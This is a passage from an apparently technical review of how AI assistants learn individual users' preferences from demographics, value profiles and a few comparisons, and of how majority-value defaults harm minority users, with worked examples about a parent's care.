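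User facts helped much more than average on the London data, raising accuracy from 47% to 62%. They also added 7 points on the Swiss data and 8 on the beer data. On the other four datasets, accuracy was 1 to 4 points lower with the facts in the prompt, but only the 3-point drop for credit cards was clearly more than chance.

The fitted priors help to explain the pattern, because they learned from data how each fact relates to choices. They too gained about 7 points from user facts in London and 8 on beer, but less than 2 points anywhere else, so the London and beer facts did contain useful information. For credit cards, where the profile held only age, gender and income, the fitted prior gained almost nothing. The language model therefore probably inferred more from those facts than they supported.

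The London profiles recorded whether a traveller had a driving licence, a car in the household or a pass for free public transport. The beer profiles recorded how often a shopper bought beer, at what price and of which type. Facts like these describe a person's circumstances and habits in the matter at hand much more directly than age or gender does. Relevant facts don't always improve accuracy, though. The profiles of electric-car shoppers included whether they could charge a car at home, and accuracy still didn't improve. But relevance does suggest which facts to look for. In the care question, whether the user lives ten minutes from the parent would probably be more useful than the user's age.

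### What demographics predict about people's judgments

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) deals with opinions and with judgments of offensive text, which are closer to values than travel and shopping are. It measures how much different descriptions of a person help to predict that person's answers.

They fine-tuned one language model to predict a person's rating of an item from the item and a description of the person. They fine-tuned a second copy on the same ratings without the description. Both then predicted ratings by people who had not contributed to the training data. If $X$ is the item, $Y$ the rating and $D$ the description, the usable information in the description is

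$$I(D \to Y \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, D)$$

where each $H$ is the log-loss of the corresponding model on those new people. The measure is therefore the drop in log-loss that the description brings. Its unit is the nat. A drop of 0.1 nats multiplies the typical probability given to the person's actual answer by $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.11.

One description listed the person's demographic facts, and another gave examples of their past judgments. The third was a value profile, a short list of values and beliefs that a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, inferred from those judgments. For example, the profile for a tolerant rater of chatbot conversations included a narrow definition of toxicity and a belief that people are responsible for their own emotional reactions. The table shows the usable information, in nats, for the three large datasets that recorded demographics.

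| Dataset | Raters | All demographic facts | One past judgment | Value profile | All past judgments supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US opinion survey | about 10,000 | 0.128 | 0.023 | 0.117 | 0.158 |
| Hateful comments | 864 | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.060 | 0.079 |
| Toxic chatbot conversations | 160 | 0.002 | 0.025 | 0.074 | 0.105 |

The past judgments, up to 32 per person, carried the most information on every dataset. Value profiles generally came second, keeping over 70% of the information in the judgments, and demographics came last. For hateful comments, a single past judgment improved predictions about five times as much as 18 demographic facts did. In a much smaller study, *Taking a SEAT*, Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025) asked five people which values they saw in 50 citizens' comments on energy policy. A language model predicted each person's answers better when its prompt showed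 how that person had labelled the sentiment, emotions, arguments and topics of ten comments, including the one whose values it was predicting.

The opinion survey is the exception to the ordering, and the closest of the three to the values an assistant needs to know. All demographic facts together raised the typical probability of a person's actual answer from 37% to 42%, slightly more than the value profile did. Nearly all of this gain came from politics. Self-described ideology alone provided 0.091 nats and party 0.069, while sex, race, income and education each provided 0.004 or less. The columns that Sorensen and colleagues grouped as identity provided 0.015 nats in total, less than one past answer did. Someone who describes themselves as conservative has already disclosed something about their values, so counting this as a success for demographics is slightly misleading.

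The method can underestimate how informative demographics are, because it measures only what one model learned to use from one dataset. With half of the raters held back for testing, the model had just 80 people from whom to learn how five demographic facts relate to judgments of toxicity. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which grouping raters by one attribute at a time predicted no better than grouping them at random, but finds that richer combinations of attributes contribute substantially. But when Sorensen and colleagues supplied all the attributes together, the gain on hateful comments was still tiny, even with 864 raters. Combining attributes may help in some datasets, but developers can't count on it.

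### When evidence about values is missing

At a cold start, the assistant has no past judgments and so no value profile. Demographics might be more useful then than in a comparison with richer evidence. In a relevant experiment, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026, *ExpertIVS*) used World Values Survey answers from 480 people in 12 countries. They turned each person's answers into a written profile using 14 prompts to a language model, one for demographics and one for each of 13 areas of values. A language model then filled in the survey as that person.

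When the profile covered the questions being asked, the model matched 90.78% of the person's answers with demographics in the profile and 90.54% without them, so demographics were almost entirely redundant. Wang and colleagues then hid one area of values at a time, such as religion, and had the model infer those answers from the other 12 areas. It matched 57.4% with demographics and 54.8% without. The scoring was lenient, since "agree" counted as a match for "strongly agree".

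Demographics therefore helped where direct evidence was missing, although by less than 3 points. The model still had far more information than an assistant has at a first meeting, because the profile covered 12 other areas of the person's values. Without that profile, the same demographic facts might add more. They included nationality, which matters in a sample from 12 countries but wouldn't distinguish between two British users asking about their parents.

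### From the group to the person

A real difference between groups can be nearly useless for predicting an individual. In a hypothetical example, users rate from 0 to 10 how strongly they favour a parent's independence over safety. Half live in cities and average 5.5, and half live in the country and average 4.5, with a standard deviation of 2 within each group. A survey of 1,000 people from each group would find a gap about 11 times its standard error, which is strong evidence that city dwellers favour independence more on average.

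A user mentions that they live in a city. If the assistant assumes that this user is on the independence side of 5, it will be wrong about 40% of the time, compared with half the time if it didn't know where the user lives.

This is because people differ much more within each group than the groups differ from each other. The variance across all users is 4.25, of which 4 lies within the groups and only 0.25 between them. Knowing the group lowers the average squared error of the assistant's estimate from 4.25 to 4. One answer from the user, with a noise variance of 4, lowers it from 4.25 to 2.06. Knowing both the group and the answer lowers it to 2.00.

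The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring an individual's characteristics from a group average. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that this is a practical risk here, because differences between individual annotators often exceed those between demographic groups.

The arithmetic also shows that group membership is more informative when the group averages are further apart relative to the spread within each group. If the two averages were 3 and 7 with the same spread inside each group, the variance between groups would equal the variance within them. Knowing the group would then halve the error, and the assistant would guess the wrong side of 5 only 16% of the time. Car ownership probably separates London travellers about this sharply, and political ideology may separate people about as sharply on some survey questions. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) notes that an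 annotator's attributes seem to matter most when the text concerns them directly, as with LGBTQ annotators and homophobic content.

Stating a user's demographics in a language model's prompt can make the model serve some users worse. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) reports that such prompts improved agreement with the groups the models already favoured and reduced agreement with the rest. The evidence comes from three English-language tasks in one collection of annotations, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

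With survey data, a developer can learn the size of each group difference instead of leaving it to the language model. In their fitted priors with user facts, Arcanjo and colleagues let the facts $z_i$ move the prior's mean and nothing else:

$$\theta_i \sim N(\mu + \Delta^{\top} z_i,\ \Sigma)$$

The matrix $\Delta$ records how far each fact shifts each preference. Arcanjo and colleagues pulled its entries strongly towards zero, so a fact had little influence unless many people's choices supported it. A city dweller who puts safety first would start from a slightly wrong mean, but because the covariance $\Sigma$ is the same for everyone, their first answer would carry as much weight as anyone else's.

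## How far can a handful of comparisons take the assistant?

Once a new user has given some evidence, the assistant can start to move away from its prior. In most of this research, the evidence is a choice between two answers to the same question. Each such comparison carries very little information. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) notes that $N$ comparisons can distinguish at most $2^N$ kinds of people, so nine comparisons can distinguish at most 512.

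One common design for a reward model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that summarises its content, and learns a weight for each number. Nine choices are too few to determine 4,096 weights, so researchers use the choices of earlier users to fix most of the model in advance and let only a small part depend on the new person.

### Mixing shared rewards

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, assume that everyone's reward is a mixture of the same few basis rewards. For person $i$, the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

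$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{B} w_{ik}\,R_k(x,y), \qquad w_{ik} \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{B} w_{ik} = 1$$

The basis rewards $R_k$ are the same for everyone, and only the weights $w_{ik}$ differ between people. LoRe fits the basis rewards and earlier users' weights together, using those users' comparisons labelled by who made them. For a new user, it keeps the basis fixed and fits only that person's $B$ weights, where $B$ is at most 50. This gives a scoring function for that person, which a developer can use to rank candidate answers or steer a language model.

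Suppose there are two basis rewards, one for how well an answer protects a parent's safety and one for how well it protects the parent's independence. (Learned basis rewards have no labels and may not match any familiar concept.) Let $w$ be the new user's weight on independence and $1-w$ the weight on safety. The user makes three comparisons, and each gap below is the score of the picked answer minus the score of the other answer.

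| The user's choice | Safety gap | Independence gap | Gap in the user's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm at home over a care home | −2 | +2 | $4w - 2$ |
| Giving up driving over keeping the car | +3 | −1 | $3 - 4w$ |
| Living alone over moving in with family | −1 | +2 | $3w - 1$ |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability of all three choices is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(4w-2)}} \times \frac{1}{1+e^{-(3-4w)}} \times \frac{1}{1+e^{-(3w-1)}}$$

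This is largest when $w$ is about 0.72. If a new answer is 1 point better than the alternative on safety and 1 point worse on independence, its score gap for this user is $0.28 - 0.72 = -0.44$, so under the model there is a 39% chance that the user picks it.

If the user had made only the first comparison, the best fit would have been $w = 1$, so a person who once preferred an alarm to a care home would count as caring only about independence. This happens because the fitting rule doesn't pull $w$ towards the average user's value, even though LoRe pools data across users to learn what people can care about.

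In a test with 1,000 simulated new users and nine comparisons from each, LoRe predicted 93.3% of choices correctly, compared with 86.4% for a non-personalised reward model. The test suited LoRe unusually well because each simulated user was a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models, and LoRe is built on the assumption that people's preferences have this form.

### Turning a person into a vector

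An earlier design, variational preference learning (VPL), does no fitting when a new user arrives. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train two networks together. An encoder reads a user's comparisons $D$ and returns a bell curve $q(z \mid D)$ over a list of numbers $z$, the latent vector, which stands for whatever distinguishes this user from others. A reward model then scores answers given $z$. Training maximises

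$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D)}\big[\log P(\text{choices} \mid z)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid D)\,\|\,N(0, I)\big)$$

The first term is larger when the model predicts the user's choices well. The second term works much like shrinkage. It is a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving the user's bell curve away from a standard one shared by all users.

Poddar and colleagues built artificial users from a dataset of answers that GPT-4 had rated on several qualities. Users of one type always preferred the more helpful answer, and users of the other type the more honest one. Given two to eight comparisons from a user, their method, VPL, predicted 75% of choices correctly, against 50% for an ordinary reward model. But they had removed the pairs on which both types agreed, so a model that couldn't distinguish the types could do no better than chance. With four types, the figures were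 61% and 53%.

Later work found that the encoder often learns nothing. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained VPL on four user types and got the same bell curve for every user, at every penalty strength they tried. Accuracy was 57%, the same as without personalisation. This failure, called posterior collapse, happens because the reward model can predict many choices from the text of the answers alone. If the reward model doesn't use $z$, the encoder can avoid the penalty entirely by returning the standard bell curve.

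Their remedy pairs each user with an imaginary opposite who makes every choice the other way round. Training pushes the encoder to assign opposite means to the user and the imaginary opposite, which it can't do if it returns the same output for everyone. Accuracy rose to about 62% with four types of user, but by only about one percentage point with two. All of these users were simulated too.

Training can also fail outright. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports that VPL's encoder began to output invalid numbers in two simulated control environments. Researchers still build on the design. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) adapts it to federated learning, in which users' data stay on their own devices.

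### Practising on many users

Meta-learning trains a model on many small learning problems, here one per user, so that it can solve a new problem from few examples.

Few-Shot Preference Optimization (FSPO) puts a user's comparisons into a language model's prompt, followed by the new question. During training, the model is given some of a user's comparisons and another question, and learns to assign a higher probability to the answer this user would prefer than to the one they would reject. It needs no further training for a new user. It uses their comparisons either to answer directly or to write a description of the person first and then an answer that suits it.

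Training an assistant to learn a user's preferences from a handful of comparisons takes comparisons from a great many people, and Singh and colleagues used language models to generate them. For general questions, they wrote 1,500 personas that varied in age, region and gender. If a persona didn't settle which of two answers the person would prefer, a model picked one at random and added a line to the persona explaining the choice, to keep later choices consistent. They also regenerated data when personas disagreed too much with one another, because a model can't carry over much from one user to another if they have little in common. That may make training easier, but it also removes some of the unusual people the model would need to train on.

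On new synthetic users, with GPT-4o as the judge, FSPO's answers beat the original model's 66% of the time after one comparison, 69% after two, 72% after four and 83% after eight. A model tuned on everyone's preferences, with no information about the user, also beat the original 72% of the time. By this measure, FSPO needed more than four of the user's own comparisons to do better than ordinary tuning.

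The test on real people involved 50 participants recruited online, who each made nine comparisons and then judged answers to 11 new questions. They preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model trained to imitate preferred answers 72% of the time. This is good evidence that training on invented users can help real ones. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from personalisation, because the participants never compared FSPO with the model tuned on everyone's preferences. Singh and colleagues also kept to questions about topics like hobbies and travel, because they were concerned that personalising on values could reinforce users' biases.

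The comparisons also take the user some effort. FSPO's answers averaged about 250 words, so a user would have to read about 4,500 words to compare nine pairs before asking about a parent.

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies meta-learning to a mixture of basis rewards like LoRe's. Its method, Meta Reward Modeling, learns two basis rewards and a shared starting point for the weights. For a new user, it adjusts the starting weights slightly to make that user's comparisons more probable. Training chooses the basis rewards and starting point so that, after this adjustment, the model predicts a user's other choices well.

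The starting point acts as a pooled prior, since one small adjustment can't move the weights far from it. When Cai and colleagues trained each user's weights separately instead, accuracy for new users on one dataset of real people fell from 64.9% to 63.1%.

Their training objective also gives extra weight to users whom the model predicts badly. If $L_i$ is the prediction error for user $i$ after the adjustment, training minimises

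$$\sum_i \sigma\!\left(\frac{L_i - \tau}{\gamma}\right) L_i, \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The threshold $\tau$ separates the harder half of users from the easier half, and $\gamma$ sets how sharply the weight changes around it. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the value used in the main experiments, a user whose error is 0.5 above the threshold gets a weight of 0.73, and one whose error is 0.5 below gets 0.27.

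### What happened with real people

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on two datasets of real people's preferences, and Cai and colleagues later ran the same methods on both. One, PRISM, contains ratings of language models' answers by 1,500 people from 75 countries, with only about four comparisons per new user. The other contains choices between summaries of Reddit posts, with 50 comparisons for each of 20 new users. The table shows the percentage of new users' choices that each method predicted correctly.

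| Method | PRISM, LoRe's original tests | PRISM, later rerun | Reddit, LoRe's original tests | Reddit, later rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-personalised | 61.0 | 64.2 | 60.0 | 67.8 |
| VPL | 58.2 | 64.0 | 62.1 | 67.7 |
| LoRe | 71.0 | 63.1 | 66.2 | 68.6 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | not tested | 64.9 | not tested | 69.0 |

On PRISM, LoRe beat the non-personalised model by 10 points in the original tests but trailed it by 1 in the rerun. The two papers selected users in nearly the same way and started from similar embeddings, so the difference probably comes from how each team trained the models. The non-personalised model did much better in the rerun, especially on Reddit, and a weak baseline makes every method compared with it look better. Bose and colleagues' own results hint at this. When they used 150 comparisons from each training user instead of 100, LoRe's lead on Reddit fell from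 6.2 points to 2.4, because the non-personalised model improved more than LoRe did.

Meta Reward Modeling gains about 1 point, or up to 2 with newer embeddings. Singh and colleagues report 82.8% for FSPO on PRISM, against 61.7% for a non-personalised model, but don't say how many comparisons they used per person. Across these methods, estimates of the benefit on PRISM range from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of 21. Until someone explains the difference, a developer shouldn't count on more than a small gain from four comparisons.

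Giving hard users extra weight made little difference to them. For the worst-served tenth of new PRISM users, it raised accuracy from 37.2% to 37.9%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. Chance explains part of that low figure. Even if the model's true accuracy were 65% for every user, the tenth with the lowest scores would average only about 40% on 12 test comparisons each. When Cai and colleagues concentrated the weight on the hardest tenth of users in each training step, results were worse than with a broader focus, both for the worst-served users and for users overall. The model may make large errors on a user because that person has unusual preferences or because they choose carelessly, and extra weight can help only in the first case.

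### People the basis leaves out

Some users remain hard to serve however many comparisons they make. Return to the basis of safety and independence, and imagine a user who cares above all about duty, believing that children should look after their parents in person. They compare two answers that are equally good for safety and independence. One has the user provide the care, and the other has them hire a carer. The predicted score gap is

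$$(1-w)\times 0 + w \times 0 = 0$$

The model gives each answer a 50% chance whatever $w$ is, so the weights would not change even if the user picked personal care in a hundred such comparisons.

Other comparisons would make matters worse. Suppose the user repeatedly prefers having their parent move in to leaving the parent alone. Moving in is also the safer option, so the model puts more weight on safety. It may then recommend a care home, which this user would consider a failure of duty. With more comparisons, the weights settle on the mixture that best fits the user's choices, and the assistant becomes more confident in a description that leaves out what matters most to them.

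LoRe also requires its weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. If one of two basis rewards favours an answer by 1 point and the other favours it by 2, LoRe predicts that every user will prefer that answer with a probability between 73% and 88%, so it can't represent anyone who prefers the alternative. Meta Reward Modeling doesn't limit its weights this way, so it can represent a person who dislikes what a basis reward favours, but it still can't add a concern that the basis lacks.

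In Bayesian terms, values that the basis can't express have a prior probability of zero. More evidence can correct a prior that is merely too narrow, but it can't raise a probability of zero.

VPL is more flexible, but the range of preferences it can represent is still fixed after training. Its reward model can produce one scoring function for each value of $z$, so it cannot accurately represent a person whose preferences match none of those functions. FSPO's limit is harder to locate. A language model that reads the comparisons as text might identify a concern that no training user had, but its training doesn't guarantee that its responses will reflect that concern.

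Minority users are more likely to be left out, because developers usually choose a basis for its average accuracy. A basis reward that matters to one user in a hundred can improve that average only slightly. Cai and colleagues saw no noticeable gain from using more than two basis rewards. Two may be enough for most PRISM users, but the basis could miss a rare concern without visibly lowering the average.

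One response is to train on a wider range of people. In *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) assembled 1.3 million personalised preference examples and report that their models adapt well to preferences not seen in training. A developer can also look for users whose choices the model repeatedly mispredicts and ask them to repeat a few comparisons. If they give the same answers, the model is probably missing something they care about.

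### What a short questionnaire can do

*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) builds the basis without using earlier users' choices. Every user answers the same questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions, picking one of several written responses to each. GPT-4o reads all the questions and responses and proposes 20 features on which the responses differ, such as humor. A small language model scores every response on each feature, and the method then fits one weight per feature, positive or negative, to the user's choices. Because the features have names, a developer can show users what the assistant has inferred about them.

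GPT-4o simulated all the users in the tests. Ten were characters from a fantasy game, with three possible actions in each situation, and eight were profiles of how people like explanations written, with four possible responses to each question. After 64 answers for each character and 50 for each profile, the method predicted 69% of the characters' new choices and 75% of the profiles', compared with 33% and 25% for guessing. A separate reward model fully trained on each user's answers predicted 64% and 72%. Thonet and colleagues also used the fitted weights to train a language model for each user. Another language model judged its responses better than the unpersonalised model's about 77% of the time.

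For the writing profiles, accuracy held up with only 16 answers, but the eight profiles were all the combinations of three either-or preferences, so three well-chosen answers could in principle identify one. Real people differ in more ways, so the assistant would probably need to ask them more questions.

The questionnaire had poor options for one of the game characters, an aggressive half-orc called Grog. GPT-4o had written the possible actions, and even those it chose for Grog scored an average of 2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.5 across all characters. The personalised model's own responses for him scored 3.3. The method had learned the direction of his preferences from his choices among mild actions, and the model could then go further in that direction than any action on the questionnaire.

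This worked because the features could capture how Grog differed from the others. The assistant can serve someone with an extreme or unusual combination of known preferences well after a few dozen answers. It would help the user who cares about duty only if the questionnaire included responses that differed in who provides the care and GPT-4o picked out that difference as a feature.

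## When does defaulting to the majority's values harm a minority user?

An assistant can fail minority users even if its prior is accurate and it is trying to serve everyone well. If it has no evidence about who is asking the care question, always recommending the care home suits the 80% of users who put safety first, and recommending it only some of the time would suit fewer people on average. A system that maximises average satisfaction therefore recommends the care home to everyone, so users who put independence first never get an answer that suits them.

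### What a noisy signal changes

Haupt (2025), in *The Economic Engineering of Personalized Experiences*, analyses a system that has some evidence about each user. In the model, each user belongs to either a majority or a minority type and sends a noisy signal of that type, such as the wording of a first message. The system is given how common the types are and how noisy the signals are, and it is designed to give as many users as possible the answer they prefer. So for each signal it picks the answer that suits the more probable type.

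With a 20% minority, the system needs evidence that favors the minority's values by more than 4 to 1 before it gives the minority's answer. The remark about forty years in the same house favored them by only 3 to 1, so the system still recommends the care home, and independence-first users are no better off than before.

Signals usually vary in strength. Suppose they lie on a scale where minority users average 0 and majority users average 1, with bell-curve noise of standard deviation $k$ around each. A signal $x$ is then $e^{(1-2x)/(2k^2)}$ times as likely to come from a minority user as from a majority user. Setting this equal to 4 gives the cut-off below which the system gives the minority's answer:

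$$x^* = \frac{1}{2} + k^2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.8}$$

If the two types were equally common, the cut-off would be halfway between them, at 1/2. With a 20% minority it is lower, and it falls as the noise increases.

| Noise $k$ | Cut-off | Minority users served correctly | Majority users served correctly | All users served correctly | Users who get the minority's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.41 | 95% | 99% | 98% | 19.8% |
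| 0.5 | 0.15 | 62% | 95% | 89% | 16.0% |
| 1 | −0.89 | 19% | 97% | 81% | 6.1% |
| 2 | −5.05 | 0.6% | 99.9% | 80% | 0.2% |

Nearly all the harm from noisy signals falls on minority users. As the noise level $k$ rises from 0.25 to 1, the share of right answers falls from 95% to 19% for the minority, but only from 98% to 81% overall. The majority gets the right answer at least 95% of the time at any noise level, and once $k$ passes about 0.6, extra noise helps it because the system relies more on the prior. Shrinkage has a similar effect on people far from the population average.

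### Why the minority's answer falls short of its share

In every row of the table, fewer than 20% of users get the minority's answer. Haupt concludes that this happens whenever the noise is symmetric, meaning that signals are wrong about both types in the same way.

For bell-curve noise the proof is short. It only has to show that the minority users who wrongly get the majority's answer outnumber the majority users who wrongly get the minority's. At the cut-off itself, the two types are equally numerous. The wrongly served minority users lie above the cut-off and the wrongly served majority users below it. At the same distance $t$ from the cut-off, the ratio of the first group to the second is

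$$e^{(1-2x^*)\,t/k^2}$$

Since $x^*$ is below 1/2, this is greater than 1 at every distance, so more minority users than majority users are wrongly served in total. The cut-off is closer to the minority's average than to the majority's, so a larger share of the minority is on the wrong side of it.

Haupt's conclusion holds for bell-curve noise but not for every kind of symmetric noise. Suppose the signal is a plain yes or no that is right 90% of the time for both types. The system follows it, so 26% of users get the minority's answer, 18% correctly and 8% by mistake, and both groups get the right answer 90% of the time. But if the signal is right only 75% of the time, the system ignores it and nobody gets the minority's answer.

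### When minority users are easier to recognise

The minority does better if its members give clearer signals. Suppose 90% of independence-first users mention the parent's long-time home, while still only 20% of safety-first users do. Among 1,000 users, 180 independence-first and 160 safety-first users then make the remark. Independence is now the better guess for anyone who makes it, so 34% of users get the minority's answer.

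In Haupt's model, the share of users who get the minority's answer can be at most twice the minority's share of the population. The system gives that answer only after signals that come from minority users at least half the time, so at most one majority user gets it for every minority user who does. With a 20% minority, the limit is 40%. The system reaches this limit if every minority user and a quarter of majority users make the remark, and the system resolves the tie in the minority's favour. All minority users then get the right answer, as do 75% of majority users.

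Minority users may have to work to get a system to recognise their preferences. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, surveyed people about the video app TikTok, and nearly 60% of respondents said they tried to influence what it would show them. Some watched uninteresting videos because they were in the right category, and others avoided topics they liked.

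In a mathematical model of a cold start, a recommender offers new users a range of content and then recommends more based on what they chose. If the recommender assumes that people choose what they like, minority users do best by exaggerating their preferences. They consume more of their group's typical content, even items they don't enjoy, and may avoid mainstream content they do enjoy. This gets them better recommendations later, but they give up more enjoyment at first than majority users do.

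Someone asking about a parent's care could do something similar by opening with a paragraph about how much the parent's independence matters. But they would need to know that the assistant would otherwise assume the opposite. Haupt and colleagues suggest ways to reduce this burden on users, such as recommending minority content more often than the evidence alone would justify, or drawing no conclusions when a user chooses content that nearly everyone likes.

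### Most people are in a minority on something

So far the minority has been a fixed group, but a user can be in the minority on one question and in the majority on the next. Suppose an assistant's answers depend on 15 preferences, that 80% of people agree on each, and that the preferences are independent of one another. The share of people who hold the majority view on all of them is

$$0.8^{15} \approx 0.035$$

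All 15 defaults would suit only about 3.5% of people. The average person would be in the minority on three of them, and about 0.4% of people would be in the minority on more than half.

Real preferences tend to be correlated, so unsuitable defaults are spread less evenly across users. In the extreme case, the same 20% of people are in the minority on all 15 preferences and get nothing but poor defaults. If the preferences were independent, nearly everyone would get a few poor defaults. The average is three per person in both cases, so a developer looking only at averages couldn't tell them apart. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) warns about users for whom a model can be wrong on formality, detail and style all at once. With a 20% minority on each of these, this would happen to 0.8% of users if the three preferences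 were independent, and to 20% if they were perfectly correlated.

Most people can be in the minority on most questions. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, give an example with five people and three yes-or-no questions. Two people answer yes to everything, and the other three each answer yes to only one question, a different one for each person. Every question has a 3-to-2 majority for yes, but three of the five people disagree with the majority on two of the three questions. An assistant that followed the majority on each question would therefore be wrong on most questions for most of its users.

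If an average of at least 75% of people agree with the default across questions, the people who disagree with it on most questions can't be a majority. For example, when average agreement is 80%, disagreements make up 20% of all person-question pairs. If a share $x$ of people each disagree on more than half of the questions, their disagreements alone make up more than $0.5x$ of all pairs. So $x$ must be less than $0.2/0.5 = 40\%$, however people's preferences are correlated. *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) describes the general rule behind this bound.

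### What decides how bad a default is

The number of people who get the wrong answer is only part of the harm, because some wrong answers do far more damage than others. Let $m$ be the share of users in the minority on a question, and $C$ the cost to one of them of acting on an answer that doesn't suit them. Suppose a minority user notices the problem and gets a better answer with probability $d$, at a cost $e$ in time and effort. The average harm per user is then

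$$m\,\big[d\,e + (1-d)\,C\big]$$

Suppose 20% of users are in the minority, with $C = 10$ and $e = 1$. If users notice and correct the problem 90% of the time, the average harm is 0.38. If they do so only 20% of the time, it is 1.64, more than four times as much, even though the default is wrong for the same people. An unwelcome tone is probably closer to the first case, and advice based on someone else's values is probably closer to the second.

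People may not notice when an answer falls short, even on something they care about a great deal. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), participants asked for truthfulness more than any other value, but sometimes picked the answer with more errors. If users can overlook factual mistakes, they can probably also overlook a value judgment hidden in which options an answer mentions.

A default can harm minority users even when they notice it doesn't suit them, if they don't change it. Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied US workplace pension plans that let employees join, leave or change their savings rate. When an employer enrolled people automatically at 2 or 3% of pay, the median employee typically took more than two years to change the rate. People who actively chose a rate picked 7% on average. Some employees also seem to treat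 a default as advice from their employer.

In their model, a moderately wrong default can harm a procrastinator more than a completely wrong one, because people change a default that is far off at once but tolerate a smaller mismatch for a long time. The firm's data fit this pattern, since employees who went on to choose higher savings rates enrolled sooner. An assistant's users may behave similarly. Someone who finds a care home unthinkable will object immediately, but someone who leans towards keeping the parent at home may just follow the recommendation. Unlike the employees, users may not realise that there was a default to change.

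The harm $C$ from a wrong answer can also differ between the two groups. With a 20% minority, the majority's answer causes less total harm only if a wrong answer harms a minority user less than four times as much as it harms a majority user. Above that ratio, the minority's answer is the best single answer.

Preference data seldom show which case applies. Halpern and colleagues explain that comparisons record which answer people prefer, but not how strongly. With one comparison per person, a population that is indifferent between two answers can look the same as one divided evenly between strong opposing views. They cite research showing that two comparisons per person can distinguish these populations, under certain assumptions about how people choose. The time people take to decide may also indicate how strongly they feel.

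### The same people, again and again

A poor default does more damage if every assistant the user tries shares it. For example, a user who puts independence first might consult three assistants about their parent. If each assistant independently had a 20% chance of favouring independence, the user would get at least one suitable answer 49% of the time. If all three default to the majority's values, the user will never get one.

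Popular models may be too alike for a minority user to gain much by switching. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that the preferences built into many leading models are much more uniform than people's, including on values that divide people politically.

Critics of algorithmic hiring similarly worry that if all companies use the same software, an applicant rejected by one will be rejected by all. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that this objection is weaker than it looks. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job whether or not the companies share an algorithm. A candidate who ranks second at one company may also rank first at the next, because the first company has already hired the top candidate.

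This reply depends on the number of jobs being fixed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if companies hired everyone who scored above some threshold, using different algorithms would get more people hired. An assistant's answers are more like the threshold case, since giving one user an independence-first answer doesn't take it away from anyone else. The reply does little, then, to reassure an independence-first user. Hedden and Raghavan also point out that bias may be easier to find and fix when every outcome comes from the same source, and this advantage of a shared algorithm could carry over to assistants.

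### The case for the majority's answer

The main argument for defaulting to the majority's values is that it gives the fewest people the wrong answer. If 98% of users agree on something, the majority's answer is wrong for 20 people in 1,000, and even perfect knowledge of each user's preference could help only those 20. With a 60–40 split, the majority's answer is still the best single guess, but it is wrong for 400 people in 1,000, so learning about the individual is worth much more. The severity of the harm also matters. If total harm is the number of people affected multiplied by the harm to each, a default that is wrong for 2% of users does as much harm as one that is wrong for 40% when it harms each of them 20 times as much.

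A similar argument exists for elections. *Proof of a theorem on majority rule* (Taylor, 1969) proves the political scientist Douglas Rae's claim that simple majority rule is the best decision rule for someone who wants to be on the losing side as rarely as possible but doesn't know in advance how they or others will vote. *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* (Schmitz and Tröger, 2010) shows that majority rule also maximises people's expected satisfaction in many settings, among rules that treat everyone alike and give nobody a reason to vote dishonestly. But in some settings where people's preferences are correlated, other rules are better for everyone.

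These results concern one decision that binds a whole group, whereas an assistant can give different users different answers, so they support a majority default only while the assistant can't tell its users apart. Rae's argument also appeals most to people who expect to win some votes and lose others, and would be less persuasive to someone who already knew they were in the minority on most questions.

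A more practical defence is that helping the minority on weak evidence can considerably harm the majority. Gârbacea argues that personalisation can serve minority users much better without making anyone else worse off. That is possible when the assistant can recognise minority users reliably, but not when the signals are noisy. In the bell-curve example with $k = 1$, a developer could serve both groups equally well by moving the cut-off back to 1/2. The share of minority users who got the right answer would rise from 19% to 69%, while the majority's share would fall from 97% to 69%. Among 1,000 users, about 101 minority users would gain the right answer and 223 majority users would lose it. This would reduce total harm only if a wrong answer harmed a minority user at least 2.2 times as much as a majority user.

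## How large is the harm in systems that have been tested?

The populations in the last few examples were invented. To measure the harm in a working system, researchers need results for each user, but most experiments with language models report only averages. A few do report results for each user, and studies of recommender systems add evidence from real people's choices of films, music and news.

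### One minority user among eight

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods of predicting which of two answers a user would prefer. It defines a minority user as someone who agrees with the majority's choice less than half the time.

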